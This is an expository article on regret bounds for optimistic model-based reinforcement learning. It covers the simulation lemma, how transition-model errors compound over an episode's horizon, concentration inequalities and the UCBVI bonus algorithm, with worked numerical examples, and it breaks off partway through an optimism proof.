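# Regret bounds for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning: how errors in the learned transition model add up

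## The learning problem, the learned model and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent starts without a full description of its environment and has to act to find out what its actions lead to. A model-based agent estimates from its observations how likely each action is to lead to each situation, then computes the best course of action for that estimate. Model-free methods such as Q-learning skip the estimate and learn the value of actions directly. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods can reach the best possible data efficiency even when data are very scarce, but that they need more memory and computation.

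Estimates from finite data contain errors, and plans based on them can lose reward. A regret bound is a proven limit on the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Many of the strongest bounds are for optimistic algorithms, which assume the best plausible outcome for actions the agent has seldom tried.

### Episodes, values and planning backward

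The standard setting is a finite Markov decision process with S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At step h the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r_h(s,a) and moves to state s' with probability P_h(s'|s,a). These probabilities form the transition model P. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state, action and step. After H steps the environment resets and a new episode begins. The agent plays K episodes, or T = HK steps in total.

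Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them in advance, so P is the only unknown. Assuming known rewards loses little generality. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) regard unknown random rewards as an easy extension, and Chen and colleagues say that relaxing the assumption leaves the statistical limits essentially unchanged.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s at step h to the end of the episode, if the agent follows π. The optimal value V*_h(s) is the highest value that any policy attains there. Since no reward exceeds 1, all values lie between 0 and H. The Bellman equation ties the optimal values at one step to those at the next:

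V*_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s,a) + Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) · V*_{h+1}(s') ], with V*_{H+1} = 0.

The bracketed term is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Replacing the maximum over a with the action that π chooses gives the corresponding equation for the value of a fixed policy π.

An agent that knows P can solve the equation from the last step backward. In one example, a machine is either working or broken, and an episode lasts H = 3 steps. Running a working machine gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.5. Servicing a working machine gives a reward of 0.6 and keeps it working. A broken machine gives no reward under either action. Servicing repairs it for the next step, and running it leaves it broken.

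| Step | State | Value of running | Value of servicing | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | working | 1 | 0.6 | 1 (run) |
| 3 | broken | 0 | 0 | 0 (either) |
| 2 | working | 1 + 0.5·1 + 0.5·0 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 1.6 (service) |
| 2 | broken | 0 | 1 | 1 (service) |
| 1 | working | 1 + 0.5·1.6 + 0.5·1 = 2.3 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 2.3 (run) |
| 1 | broken | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 (service) |

The best action for a working machine changes from step to step, even though the machine's behavior does not, because there is less time left to profit from a machine in good order. An agent that ran the machine at every step, whatever its state, would earn 1.75 on average from a working start, 0.55 less than the optimum.

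### The learned model

A learning agent has no P to put into this calculation, so it counts. The visit count N_h^k(s,a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s at step h before episode k. Write N_h^k(s,a,s') for the number of those visits after which the next state was s'. The learned model is the observed frequency:

P̂_h^k(s'|s,a) = N_h^k(s,a,s') / N_h^k(s,a).

The simplest use of P̂ is to plug it into the Bellman equation in place of P and plan backward as before. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the most natural model-based algorithm for an agent with a simulator, which can sample any state and action any number of times. The lack of a simulator matters a great deal for an agent that learns from episodes, because it can sample only the states and actions it reaches.

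Suppose the agent has run the working machine ten times at step 1, the machine broke seven times, and all its other estimates are exact. P̂ then gives a breakdown probability of 0.7, while the true probability is 0.5. The value of running under P̂ is 1 + 0.3·1.6 + 0.7·1 = 2.18, just below the 2.2 for servicing, so the agent services and loses 0.1 per episode. Ten trials produce seven or more breakdowns about 17% of the time. The standard deviation of the estimated probability is about 0.16 after ten visits and 0.016 after a thousand, and in general it shrinks like 1/√N.

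### Regret

Let s_1^k be the state in which episode k starts, and π^k the policy that the agent fixes before that episode on the basis of all earlier ones. Its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V*_1(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1^k) ].

Every term is at least zero. The terms compare expected values, so a lucky run of rewards within an episode does not reduce the regret. An agent that always services the working machine at step 1 and acts optimally afterwards has a regret of 0.1·K. This regret is linear in K because the agent loses the same expected amount, 0.1, in every episode.

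A regret bound that grows like √K implies that the average loss per episode goes to zero as K grows. If Regret(K) ≤ C√K for some number C that does not depend on K, the average loss is at most C/√K. Running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on the total loss and halves the bound on the average.

Such a bound also yields a single good policy. Chen and colleagues pick one of the K policies at random after the last episode. When all episodes start in the same state, the expected gap between that policy's value and the optimal value is exactly the expected regret divided by K. If the regret is of order √(H³SAK), about H³SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal.

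Regret is random because the policies depend on the history that the agent happened to observe (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019, *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*). Bounds therefore usually hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". With δ = 0.01, this means that if one repeated the entire run of K episodes many times in the same environment, at most about one run in a hundred would exceed the bound. This guarantee applies to every environment of the given size, not just to an average over environments. Choosing a small δ increases the bound only slightly. In the bounds of Azar and colleagues, δ appears only in the logarithm ln(5HSAT/δ), so making δ a hundred times smaller adds about 4.6 to that logarithm.

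### Planning with the learned model as if it were true

The agent that wrongly services its machine loses 0.1, and more episodes do not correct its mistake. It no longer runs the machine at step 1, so the count for that action stays at ten and the estimate stays at 0.7.

An agent that always follows the best plan under the learned model P̂ can get stuck on the worse of two actions. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state with reward 1/2, while a risky action leads to a state with reward 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise to a state with reward 0. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses this pair with unknown rewards; here the rewards are known and the transitions are unknown. The agent tries each action once and then always follows the best plan under P̂. With probability 1/4, its first trial of the risky action leads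 to the state with reward 0. P̂ then gives that action a value of 0, so the agent takes the safe action from then on and loses 1/4 in expected reward per episode, or about 250,000 over a million episodes. Later failures can also lower the risky action's estimated value below 1/2 and leave the agent stuck. Even if the agent breaks ties in favour of the risky action, the total probability of getting stuck is 1/3.

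Foster and Rakhlin trace the failure to partial feedback: the agent learns only about the action it takes. If it also saw where the other action would have led, the same greedy planning would work. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove both points for Markov decision processes. Every purely greedy algorithm has linear regret on some finite problem with unknown transitions or rewards. But in problems such as stock control, where the only unknown is customer demand and the agent's orders do not influence it, every episode gives information about every policy. Greedy planning then has regret of order H²|Ξ|√K up to logarithmic factors, where |Ξ| is the number of demand levels. It also beat an optimistic variant in a small simulation of 250 episodes.

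An agent can explore by occasionally taking random actions. In problems with a single step and no states, called bandits, Foster and Rakhlin show that this gives a regret of order A^(1/3)·T^(2/3) up to logarithms, compared with √(AT) for optimism, where A is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. For two actions and a million rounds, these expressions are roughly 12,600 and 1,400. Random actions can do far worse over many steps, and Azar and colleagues warn that learning may take exponentially long. If reaching a reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, each among four actions, choosing uniformly at random finds it about once in a trillion episodes.

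Optimism in the face of uncertainty means planning with the highest values that are still plausible given the data. The planner gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks with more visits. A rarely tried action therefore keeps a high planned value until more visits lower it, so each choice either yields high reward or improves the model.

### Stage-dependent and stationary dynamics

The machine had the same breakdown probability at every step, so its dynamics are stationary, or time-homogeneous. If the machine wore out during the episode, so that running it at step 3 broke it more often than running it at step 1, the dynamics would be stage-dependent, also called time-inhomogeneous or nonstationary. Under stationary dynamics, the agent can pool its visits to a state-action pair from all H steps, as Azar and colleagues do. Under stage-dependent dynamics, it must estimate the transition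 probabilities separately for each step, which means H times as many unknowns from the same number of observations.

For stationary dynamics, Azar and colleagues obtain regret of order √(HSAT) once T is large enough, which equals H√(SAK) because T = HK. Treating each state-step pair as a separate state turns a stage-dependent process into a stationary one with HS states, so replacing S with HS changes the bound from H√(SAK) to √(H³SAK). The same substitution can increase the smaller terms of a bound by a larger factor. For example, H²S²A becomes H⁴S²A. A stage-dependent bound also covers stationary processes, since they are the special case in which all the P_h are equal, but it is then looser than necessary by a factor of √H.

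Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate in either setting, so the extra √H is not an artefact of the conversion. In their hard stage-dependent problem, the agent can wait in a starting state, and exactly one action, in one state, at one step, slightly raises its chance of reaching a state that gives reward until the end of the episode. Finding that combination amounts to solving a bandit problem with about HSA actions and total rewards of order H, so the regret is of order H·√(HSA·K).

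Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use T for the number of episodes, while Azar and colleagues use it for the number of steps. The expression √(H²SAT) is therefore the stationary rate when T counts episodes and the stage-dependent rate when T counts steps.

| Dynamics | With K episodes | If T counts steps | If T counts episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | H√(SAK) | √(HSAT) | √(H²SAT) |
| Stage-dependent | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAT) | √(H³SAT) |

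Recent work uses both settings. Chen and colleagues analyse stage-dependent dynamics, while *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) treats the stationary case. Its proofs use the fact that when dynamics and rewards are the same at every step, having more steps left never lowers a state's optimal value. Stage-dependent problems lack this property, so not every stationary result carries over to them by substitution. From here on, dynamics are stage-dependent and T counts steps, unless a result is labelled "stationary".

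### A running example

To compare the rates, we can use an example with S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps and K = 1,000,000 episodes. The total reward in an episode is at most 20, so no agent's regret can exceed HK = 20 million. A regret bound is informative only if it is below that.

The agent has SAH = 800 combinations of state, action and step to learn about, each with its own probabilities over ten next states. Only 760 of them matter, because nothing follows the last step. Each step of the episode occurs a million times, so if visits were spread evenly, every combination would get 25,000, enough to estimate a single transition probability to within about 0.003. Actual visits are uneven because some states may be hard to reach and a good policy avoids poor states.

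Ignoring constants and logarithms, the optimal rate √(H³SAK) for stage-dependent dynamics is about 566,000, or 0.57 per episode. If the dynamics were stationary, H√(SAK) would be about 126,000. The average loss falls only as 1/√K, so reaching 0.1 per episode under stage-dependent dynamics would take about 32 million episodes.

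## How transition errors add up within one episode

At the start of an episode, the agent's learned model is slightly wrong at many state-action pairs, so its policy's value under the model differs from the policy's value in the real environment. The size of this difference depends on how the one-step errors combine over the H steps of the episode.

In a small example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a good state. After each step it stays there with probability 0.95, and otherwise it moves to a bad state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave. The agent has no choices to make, and the probability of staying is 0.97 in its learned model. Over H = 20 steps the true value is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁹ = 12.83, while the value under the model is 15.21, so an error of 0.02 in one probability causes an error of 2.38 in the value.

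### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is an exact formula for this gap. Fix a policy π. Let V_h(s) be its value in the real environment from step h onward, and V̂_h(s) its value under the learned model. Then

V̂_1(s_1) − V_1(s_1) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E[ Σ_s' ( P̂_h(s'|s_h,a_h) − P_h(s'|s_h,a_h) ) · V̂_{h+1}(s') ].

The expectation is over the states and actions that π produces in the real environment, starting from s_1. The inner sum is the one-step error, which is the difference between the average value of the next state under the learned model and under the real environment, with both averages using the model's values.

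The proof needs only the two Bellman equations for π. With a = π_h(s), they are

V̂_h(s) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s' P̂_h(s'|s,a) · V̂_{h+1}(s')

V_h(s) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s').

Subtract the lower equation from the upper one, and the rewards cancel. Then add and subtract Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) · V̂_{h+1}(s'), the model's values averaged with the true probabilities. This leaves

V̂_h(s) − V_h(s) = Σ_s' ( P̂_h − P_h )(s'|s,a) · V̂_{h+1}(s') + Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) · ( V̂_{h+1}(s') − V_{h+1}(s') ).

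The first sum on the right is the one-step error at step h. The second is the value gap at step h + 1, averaged over the next state in the real environment. Applying the equation to that gap gives the one-step error at step h + 1 plus a gap at step h + 2, and so on. The expansion ends after step H, where both values are zero.

The argument holds for any P̂, wherever it came from and however large its errors are. The one-step errors add up without multiplying one another. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state the lemma in this form with one more sum, for the expected differences in reward along the same path. That sum is useful even when the agent knows the rewards, because it includes the bonuses that an optimistic planner adds to them.

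In the two-state example, the one-step error in the good state is 0.02 · V̂_{h+1}(good), since the bad state has value zero. The error in the bad state is zero.

| Step h | Chance that the agent is still in the good state | V̂_{h+1}(good) | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.65 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 14.07 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 13.47 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.630 | 8.75 | 0.110 |
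| 19 | 0.397 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.377 | 0 | 0 |

The twenty contributions sum to 2.38, as they must, and the first ten steps account for 1.94 of that. An error at the last step contributes nothing, because no reward follows it.

### The mirror form, and why regret proofs rarely start from it

One can also add and subtract the true values averaged with the model's probabilities. The same steps then give

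V̂_1(s_1) − V_1(s_1) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} Ê[ Σ_s' ( P̂_h(s'|s_h,a_h) − P_h(s'|s_h,a_h) ) · V_{h+1}(s') ],

where Ê means that the learned model generates the states. In the example the first two contributions become 0.249 and 0.234 and the nineteenth 0.012, and the total is again 2.38. Foster and Rakhlin prove the lemma in this mirror form.

Both forms are true, but they weight the errors differently. Suppose an action leads to a rare state x once in a hundred tries, and the agent has tried it once and happened to land in x. The model now gives x probability 1, so the mirror form counts every error at x in full, while the real-environment form gives it weight 0.01, the true probability of reaching x. This matters for regret because the agent often visits the state-action pairs that have large weight in the real environment, so their visit counts rise and their errors shrink. A proof that uses the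 mirror form could be left with large errors at states the agent rarely visits.

The mirror form makes each one-step error easier to bound because it uses the true values of a fixed policy, which do not depend on the agent's data. It suits the setting where the agent has a simulator, since it then does not matter which pairs the policy reaches. Jamieson, in a 2026 University of Washington lecture on that setting, gives the mirror form for discounted problems, which have no fixed horizon and weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. In these problems a single matrix, the inverse of I − γP̂^π, adds up the policy's discounted visits in the learned model.

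The lemma compares one policy in two models, while regret compares two policies in one environment. If π̂ is the best policy under the learned model and π* the truly best one, then

V^{π*} − V^{π̂} ≤ ( V^{π*} − V̂^{π*} ) + ( V̂^{π̂} − V^{π̂} ),

because π̂ does at least as well as π* under the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this to bound the loss from planning with a wrong model by twice the simulation error.

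The two brackets contribute very differently to regret, though. When the agent wrongly services its machine at step 1, the right-hand bracket is zero because the model gives the correct value for the agent's own policy. The loss of 0.1 comes from a model error on a path the agent no longer takes, and the left-hand bracket, 2.3 − 2.18 = 0.12, covers all of it.

If the planned value is at least V*, as optimism requires, the loss in an episode is at most the planned value minus the true value of the policy the agent plays. The simulation lemma, in the form that takes expectations in the real environment, applies to this difference. Foster and Rakhlin stress that an error measured along the agent's own policy is easier to control than one measured along an unknown policy. They also warn that without optimism, small changes in the estimated values can in general degrade the resulting policy exponentially.

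### One factor H for the steps, one for the value at stake

The lemma gives a bound on the total error once the one-step errors are bounded. Suppose the L1 error of the learned model, Σ_s' |P̂_h(s'|s,a) − P_h(s'|s,a)|, is at most ε for every s, a and h. This L1 error is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of next states. No value exceeds H, so each one-step error is at most εH, and H of them add up to at most εH².

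One factor of H is the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other is the reward that a wrong transition can affect. At a fixed one-step accuracy, doubling the episode length can therefore quadruple the error. The confidence bounds in the next section show how small ε is after a given number of visits.

In the example ε is 0.04, because the model has 0.02 too much probability on the good state and 0.02 too little on the bad one. The crude bound is therefore 0.04 · 20² = 16, nearly seven times the true gap of 2.38. It is possible to account for the whole difference:

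- Only the 0.02 of probability that moves to the good state matters. Using it in place of the 0.04 halves the bound to 8.
- After step h at most 20 − h steps of reward remain, 9.5 on average, not 20. This brings the bound to 3.8.
- Under the model, too, the agent eventually falls out of the good state, so the remaining value is somewhat below 20 − h. This gives 3.20.
- The agent is in the good state at late steps less and less often. Weighting each step by that chance gives 2.38.

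The first two corrections hold in general. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every next-state value leaves the one-step error unchanged. These values lie between 0 and H − h, so subtracting (H − h)/2 makes them at most (H − h)/2 in size, and the total error is then at most εH(H − 1)/4. This bound is a quarter of the crude one or slightly less, and it grows with H at the same rate.

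Papers may describe this growth as linear or quadratic in the horizon H, depending on how they treat the maximum value. Foster and Rakhlin scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The maximum value is then 1 instead of H, and the error grows like εH. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also calls the accumulation linear in the horizon, but keeps the maximum value as a separate factor. With rewards of up to 1 per step, as here, the maximum value is H, so both bounds grow like H².

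### From Kearns and Singh to current forms

The simulation lemma goes back to Kearns and Singh (1998); the full version of their conference paper appeared as *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted an algorithm that provably reaches near-optimal reward after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Earlier guarantees for general problems held only in the limit of infinite data. Their algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and it plans in a model that keeps the known states and merges all others into one absorbing state. The lemma determines how many tries are enough for that plan to be reliable.

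The proof works path by path. It sets aside paths that cross a transition of probability β or less, since they contribute little to the value. On the remaining paths, an additive error α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/β, so over H steps the probability of the whole path changes by a factor between (1 − α/β)^H and (1 + α/β)^H. Balancing the errors from the two groups of paths gives β = √α. Because of this square root, every transition probability must be accurate to the order of (target error / (S·H·G))², where G is the largest possible return. For S = 10, H = 20, G = 20 and a target error of 1 in the total reward, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants. The number of visits needed for a state to count as known then grows with the fourth power of S·H·G.

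The telescoping proof requires much less accuracy. For H = 20, the bound εH(H − 1)/4 is below 1 once the L1 error is below about 0.0105, or roughly 0.001 for each of ten next states. Lobel and Parr trace the switch from measuring errors in single entries to measuring error in the whole distribution to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

By 2017 the lemma had reached the form that regret proofs use. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) states it for any two episodic processes with stage-dependent transitions and rewards, so exchanging their roles gives the mirror form. The paper also writes the expectation as a sum over all state-action pairs, with each pair's error multiplied by the probability that the policy reaches the pair at step h. This groups the errors by where they occur, so a proof can treat rarely reached pairs separately, as the paper does. Belomestny and colleagues use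 the lemma twice, once for an algorithm that plans with the most favorable plausible model and once for an algorithm that adds bonuses to rewards.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the simulation lemma to policies that choose actions from the entire history rather than the current state. Extending it to episodes without a fixed end is harder. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. If the model gives the agent a 0.01 chance per step of leaving some state and the true chance is zero, the model predicts that the agent will leave after about a hundred steps, when in fact it never will. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) therefore proves a simulation lemma only under a condition that relates the model's accuracy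 to the policy's value in the model. The smallest cost per step must also be positive, and the error grows in inverse proportion to it.

### When the H² is tight

Lobel and Parr settled how much of the bound is real. The usual recursion, they point out, lets the model misplace a fresh ε/2 of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all the probability there is. They track the overlap of the two state distributions instead, meaning the probability mass that the real environment and the model have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of it, so after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)^t is left. The expected rewards at that point can differ by at most the part that no longer overlaps, and summing over the episode gives

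|V̂_1 − V_1| ≤ H − (2/ε) · ( 1 − (1 − ε/2)^H ).

A pair of models attains this bound exactly. The agent stays in the good state forever under one model and leaves it permanently with probability ε/2 at each step under the other. For ε = 0.04 and H = 20, their values are 20 and 16.62, a gap of 3.38, compared with 3.8 from the linear bound. The 0.95/0.97 pair has the same structure but a smaller gap, because the agent leaves the good state under both models.

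For small ε the exact expression reduces to εH(H − 1)/4, so the worst-case error does grow as H², with the same constant as the linear bound, as long as ε is small compared with 1/H. For larger ε the linear bound becomes very loose. With ε = 0.4 and H = 20 it is 38, although no two values can differ by more than 20, and the exact bound is 15.1. The same happens in discounted problems, where the classical bound is γε/(2(1 − γ)²). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.04 this is 198, although the largest possible value is 100, and Lobel and Parr's bound is 66. The improvement matters little for regret over many episodes, because the errors on frequently visited pairs soon become small and the linear bound is then nearly exact.

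*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this result that further gains must come from what the model learns to predict well, not from a sharper analysis of the gap. This is right if only the model's L1 error is known. The worst case occurs only when every error pushes the value in the same direction at every step. Estimates from visit counts have random errors, which partly cancel when one averages values over next states. Variance arguments later use this cancellation to show that less error accumulates.

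Practitioners often report that errors in learned models compound far worse than H² suggests. Jiang attributes this to the one-step errors. Many deep-learning systems train a deterministic model to minimize the distance between its predicted next state and the actual one. If the true next position is 3.00 and the model predicts 3.01, the distance is tiny, but the two distributions do not overlap, so the L1 error is 2, the largest possible. The lemma still holds, but the bound in terms of ε is useless. It becomes useful again if nearby states have similar values under the model, because the one-step error is then at most a constant times the distance. A model built from visit counts avoids this problem because it estimates the probabilities directly.

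## Confidence bounds and optimistic planning

By the simulation lemma, the value gap in an episode is a sum of one-step errors at the state-action pairs the policy reaches. Each error has the form Σ_s' (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)) · V(s'), or (P̂ − P)V for short, where V(s') is the value of next state s'. Concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of random draws can be from its expected value, bound this error after n visits to the pair. An optimistic agent adds the largest plausible error to each estimate and plans with the result.

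### How wrong the learned model can be after n visits

Take a function V that gives every next state a value between 0 and H and does not depend on the data. Each visit draws a next state from P, and with it a number V(s'). The average of these n numbers is P̂V, and its expected value is PV. By Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent, bounded numbers, with probability at least 1 − δ',

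|(P̂ − P)V| ≤ H · √( ln(2/δ') / (2n) ).

The number of states S does not appear, because the agent averages n numbers however many next states there are.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of V, as if the next value were 0 or H with even odds. Values often vary much less than that. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance Var_P(V) of the next state's value:

|(P̂ − P)V| ≤ √( 2 · Var_P(V) · ln(2/δ') / n ) + 2H · ln(2/δ') / (3n).

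The variance of a number between 0 and H is at most H²/4, and at that maximum the first term equals Hoeffding's bound. The 1/n term accounts for rare events. For example, a next state with value H that occurs once in a thousand tries adds little variance, but after a hundred visits the agent has probably not seen it.

The agent does not know P, so it cannot compute Var_P(V). Chen and colleagues quote an "empirical" Bernstein inequality that uses the variance under P̂ instead. This inequality applies only after at least two visits, and the constant in its 1/n term is 7/3 instead of 2/3.

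### Why V must be fixed in advance

Suppose an action leads to ten equally likely next states, and the agent has tried it 100 times. If we assign the value 20 to five of the states and 0 to the other five before looking at the data, the error (P̂ − P)V has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.0.

If we choose V after the 100 visits, setting it to 20 for every state that came up more often than expected and to 0 for the rest, the error is always positive and averages about 2.4. With 1,000 equally likely next states, a V chosen this way has an error of about 18 out of a possible 20, while a V fixed in advance still has an error of about 1.0.

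The agent computes the optimistic value V^k from the same episodes as P̂, so the two are dependent even though V^k is not chosen to be the worst case. For example, if the agent happened to land in some state often, that state's actions have higher visit counts and smaller bonuses, which tends to lower the state's planned value. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not apply to (P̂ − P)V^k. Azar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both identify this dependence as the hard part of the analysis.

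One way around it is to apply the inequality to the optimal value V*, which the agent does not know but which no data can change. The other is to bound the error for every V at once. As before, the error for any V with values between 0 and H is at most H/2 times the L1 distance ‖P̂ − P‖₁. Weissman and four co-authors showed in 2003 that, with probability at least 1 − δ',

‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ √( 2 · ln((2^S − 2)/δ') / n ) ≤ √( 2S · ln(2/δ') / n ).

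The factor S comes from counting sets of next states, since the L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which P̂ overestimates the probability of any such set. There are 2^S − 2 of these sets, excluding the empty set and the full one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the overestimate for each set, and a union bound over all of them divides the failure probability by their number. The logarithm of 2^S is about 0.7·S, so the L1 error is of order √(S/n).

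Weissman later returned to the problem with Mardia, Jiao and colleagues in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2018). The paper improves a classical bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, for every n and S. The improvement is largest when S is large, and it also gives tighter L1 bounds.

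### The good event

Suppose an agent runs a machine ten times, sees seven breakdowns, and stops because of them. The number of visits then depends on the outcomes, so a concentration inequality for a fixed number of visits does not apply.

We can repair this by treating the next states for each state, action and step as a list drawn from P in advance, with each visit revealing the next entry. Whatever determines the number of visits, the agent's estimate uses the first n entries for some n. If the inequality holds for the first n entries for every n from 1 to K, it also holds for the number of visits the agent has made.

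The running example has 800 combinations of state, action and step, each visited up to a million times, so this takes 800 million inequalities. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For a total failure probability of δ = 0.01, each inequality may fail with probability δ' = 0.01/(800 million). This raises ln(2/δ') from 5.3 to 25.8 and makes Hoeffding's bound 2.2 times as large. Chen and colleagues use the much smaller δ' = δ/(100·S²A²H²K²), which raises the logarithm to about 50. They say they chose it for technical convenience.

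The table gives the bounds for H = 20 and S = 10. The Bernstein row uses the two-state example from the previous section, where the next state's value at step 1 is about 12.5 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 2.7.

| Bound | One inequality, n = 100 | One inequality, n = 10,000 | All 800 million, n = 100 | All 800 million, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
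| Error for any V (L1 distance times H/2) | 4.8 | 0.48 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Error for a fixed V (Hoeffding) | 3.3 | 0.33 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Error for a fixed V (Bernstein) | 1.6 | 0.095 | 5.4 | 0.23 |

With 100 times as many visits, most of these bounds shrink by a factor of ten. The Bernstein bound in the last two columns shrinks by a factor of 23, because the 1/n term makes up most of it at n = 100. All the bounds are conservative. In the two-state example, the actual error after 100 visits has a standard deviation of 0.27, a twentieth of the 5.4 bound in the table.

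With only ten states, fixing V in advance lowers the bound only from 8.0 to 7.2, because the logarithm of 800 million is larger than 0.7·S. With 1,000 states and 10,000 visits, the bound would be 0.78 with V fixed in advance and 3.8 otherwise. Many proofs, including that of Azar and colleagues, use a simpler L1 bound with S multiplying the logarithm. For ten states and n = 100, that version gives 2.27, which exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions.

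A regret proof also needs to bound sums over many episodes, whose terms depend on one another because each episode influences all later policies. One such term is the difference between the expected planned value of the next state, PV^k_{h+1}, and the planned value of the state the agent actually reaches. The agent computes V^k before episode k begins, so V^k does not depend on the draw of the next state. The difference therefore has mean zero given everything that happened earlier, and a running sum of such differences is a martingale.

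If each of n terms is at most B in size, Azuma's inequality bounds the size of their sum by B·√(2n·ln(2/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Freedman's inequality, the counterpart of Bernstein's, gives the bound √(2W·ln(2/δ)) + (2/3)·B·ln(2/δ), where W is an upper limit on the sum of the terms' conditional variances given the past. In the running example, with 20 million steps, B = 20 and δ = 0.01, Azuma's bound is about 291,000. If the standard deviation at every step were 2.7, Freedman's bound would be about 40,000.

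The good event is the event that all the inequalities a proof uses hold at once. Azar and colleagues include bounds on (P̂ − P)V*, on each individual transition probability, on the L1 distance between P̂ and P, and on several martingale sums, with constants chosen so that the event has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of a regret proof assumes the good event and proceeds by algebra. If the good event fails, the proof gives only the trivial regret bound of HK.

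### Planning with bonuses

UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, is the algorithm of Azar and colleagues. It adds a bonus to every reward and then plans backward as if P̂ were true. Its simplest form uses Hoeffding's bound as the bonus:

b_h^k(s,a) = H · √( ln(2/δ') / (2·N_h^k(s,a)) ).

Before episode k the agent does the following.

1. It sets V^k_{H+1} = 0.
2. For each step h from H down to 1, it computes an optimistic value for every state and action: Q_h^k(s,a) = min{ H, r_h(s,a) + P̂_h^k V^k_{h+1}(s,a) + b_h^k(s,a) }. If it has never tried the action there at that step, it sets Q_h^k(s,a) = H.
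3. In each state it takes the highest of these values as V_h^k(s), and the action that attains it as π_h^k(s).

The agent then plays π^k for one episode, updates the counts and plans again. Planning takes about as much computation as solving a known problem of the same size. Azar and colleagues note that the agent can replan only after collecting enough new observations, without worsening the order of the regret.

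Taking the minimum with H is called clipping. Without it, an agent with no data could estimate a value of 400 for a 20-step episode, 20 for each step, when the total reward can be at most 20. A tighter limit is H − h + 1, the most reward still available from step h. Azar and colleagues also never let Q_h^k(s,a) rise above its value in the previous episode. The estimate remains an upper bound because the previous value was already one.

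With ln(2/δ') = 25.8, this bonus falls below H only at the 13th visit, so the planner treats a pair with fewer visits like an untried one. Azar and colleagues analyse a far larger bonus, 7HL/√N, where L = ln(5SAT/δ). In the stationary version of the running example, L is about 26.7, so their bonus stays above H for the first 35,000 visits.

### Why the planned value is never too low

On the good event, V_h^k(s) is at least V*_h(s) for every state, step and episode. The proof is by backward induction over the steps and uses only one part of the good event, that |(P̂_h^k − P_h)V*_{h+1}| ≤ b_h^k for every state, action, step and episode.

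After the last step both values are zero, so the claim holds at H + 1. Suppose it holds at step h + 1, and take any state s and action a. If Q_h^k(s,a) is H, because of clipping or because the agent has never tried the action, it cannot be too low, since no true value exceeds H. Otherwise, compare it with the true optimal value of the action, Q*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + P_h V*_{h+1}(s,a). The rewards cancel, which leaves

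Q_h^k − Q*_h = b_h^k + P̂_h^k V^k_{h+1} − P_h V*_{h+1}

≥ b_h^k + P̂_h^k V*_{h+1} − P_h V*_{h+1}

≥ 0.

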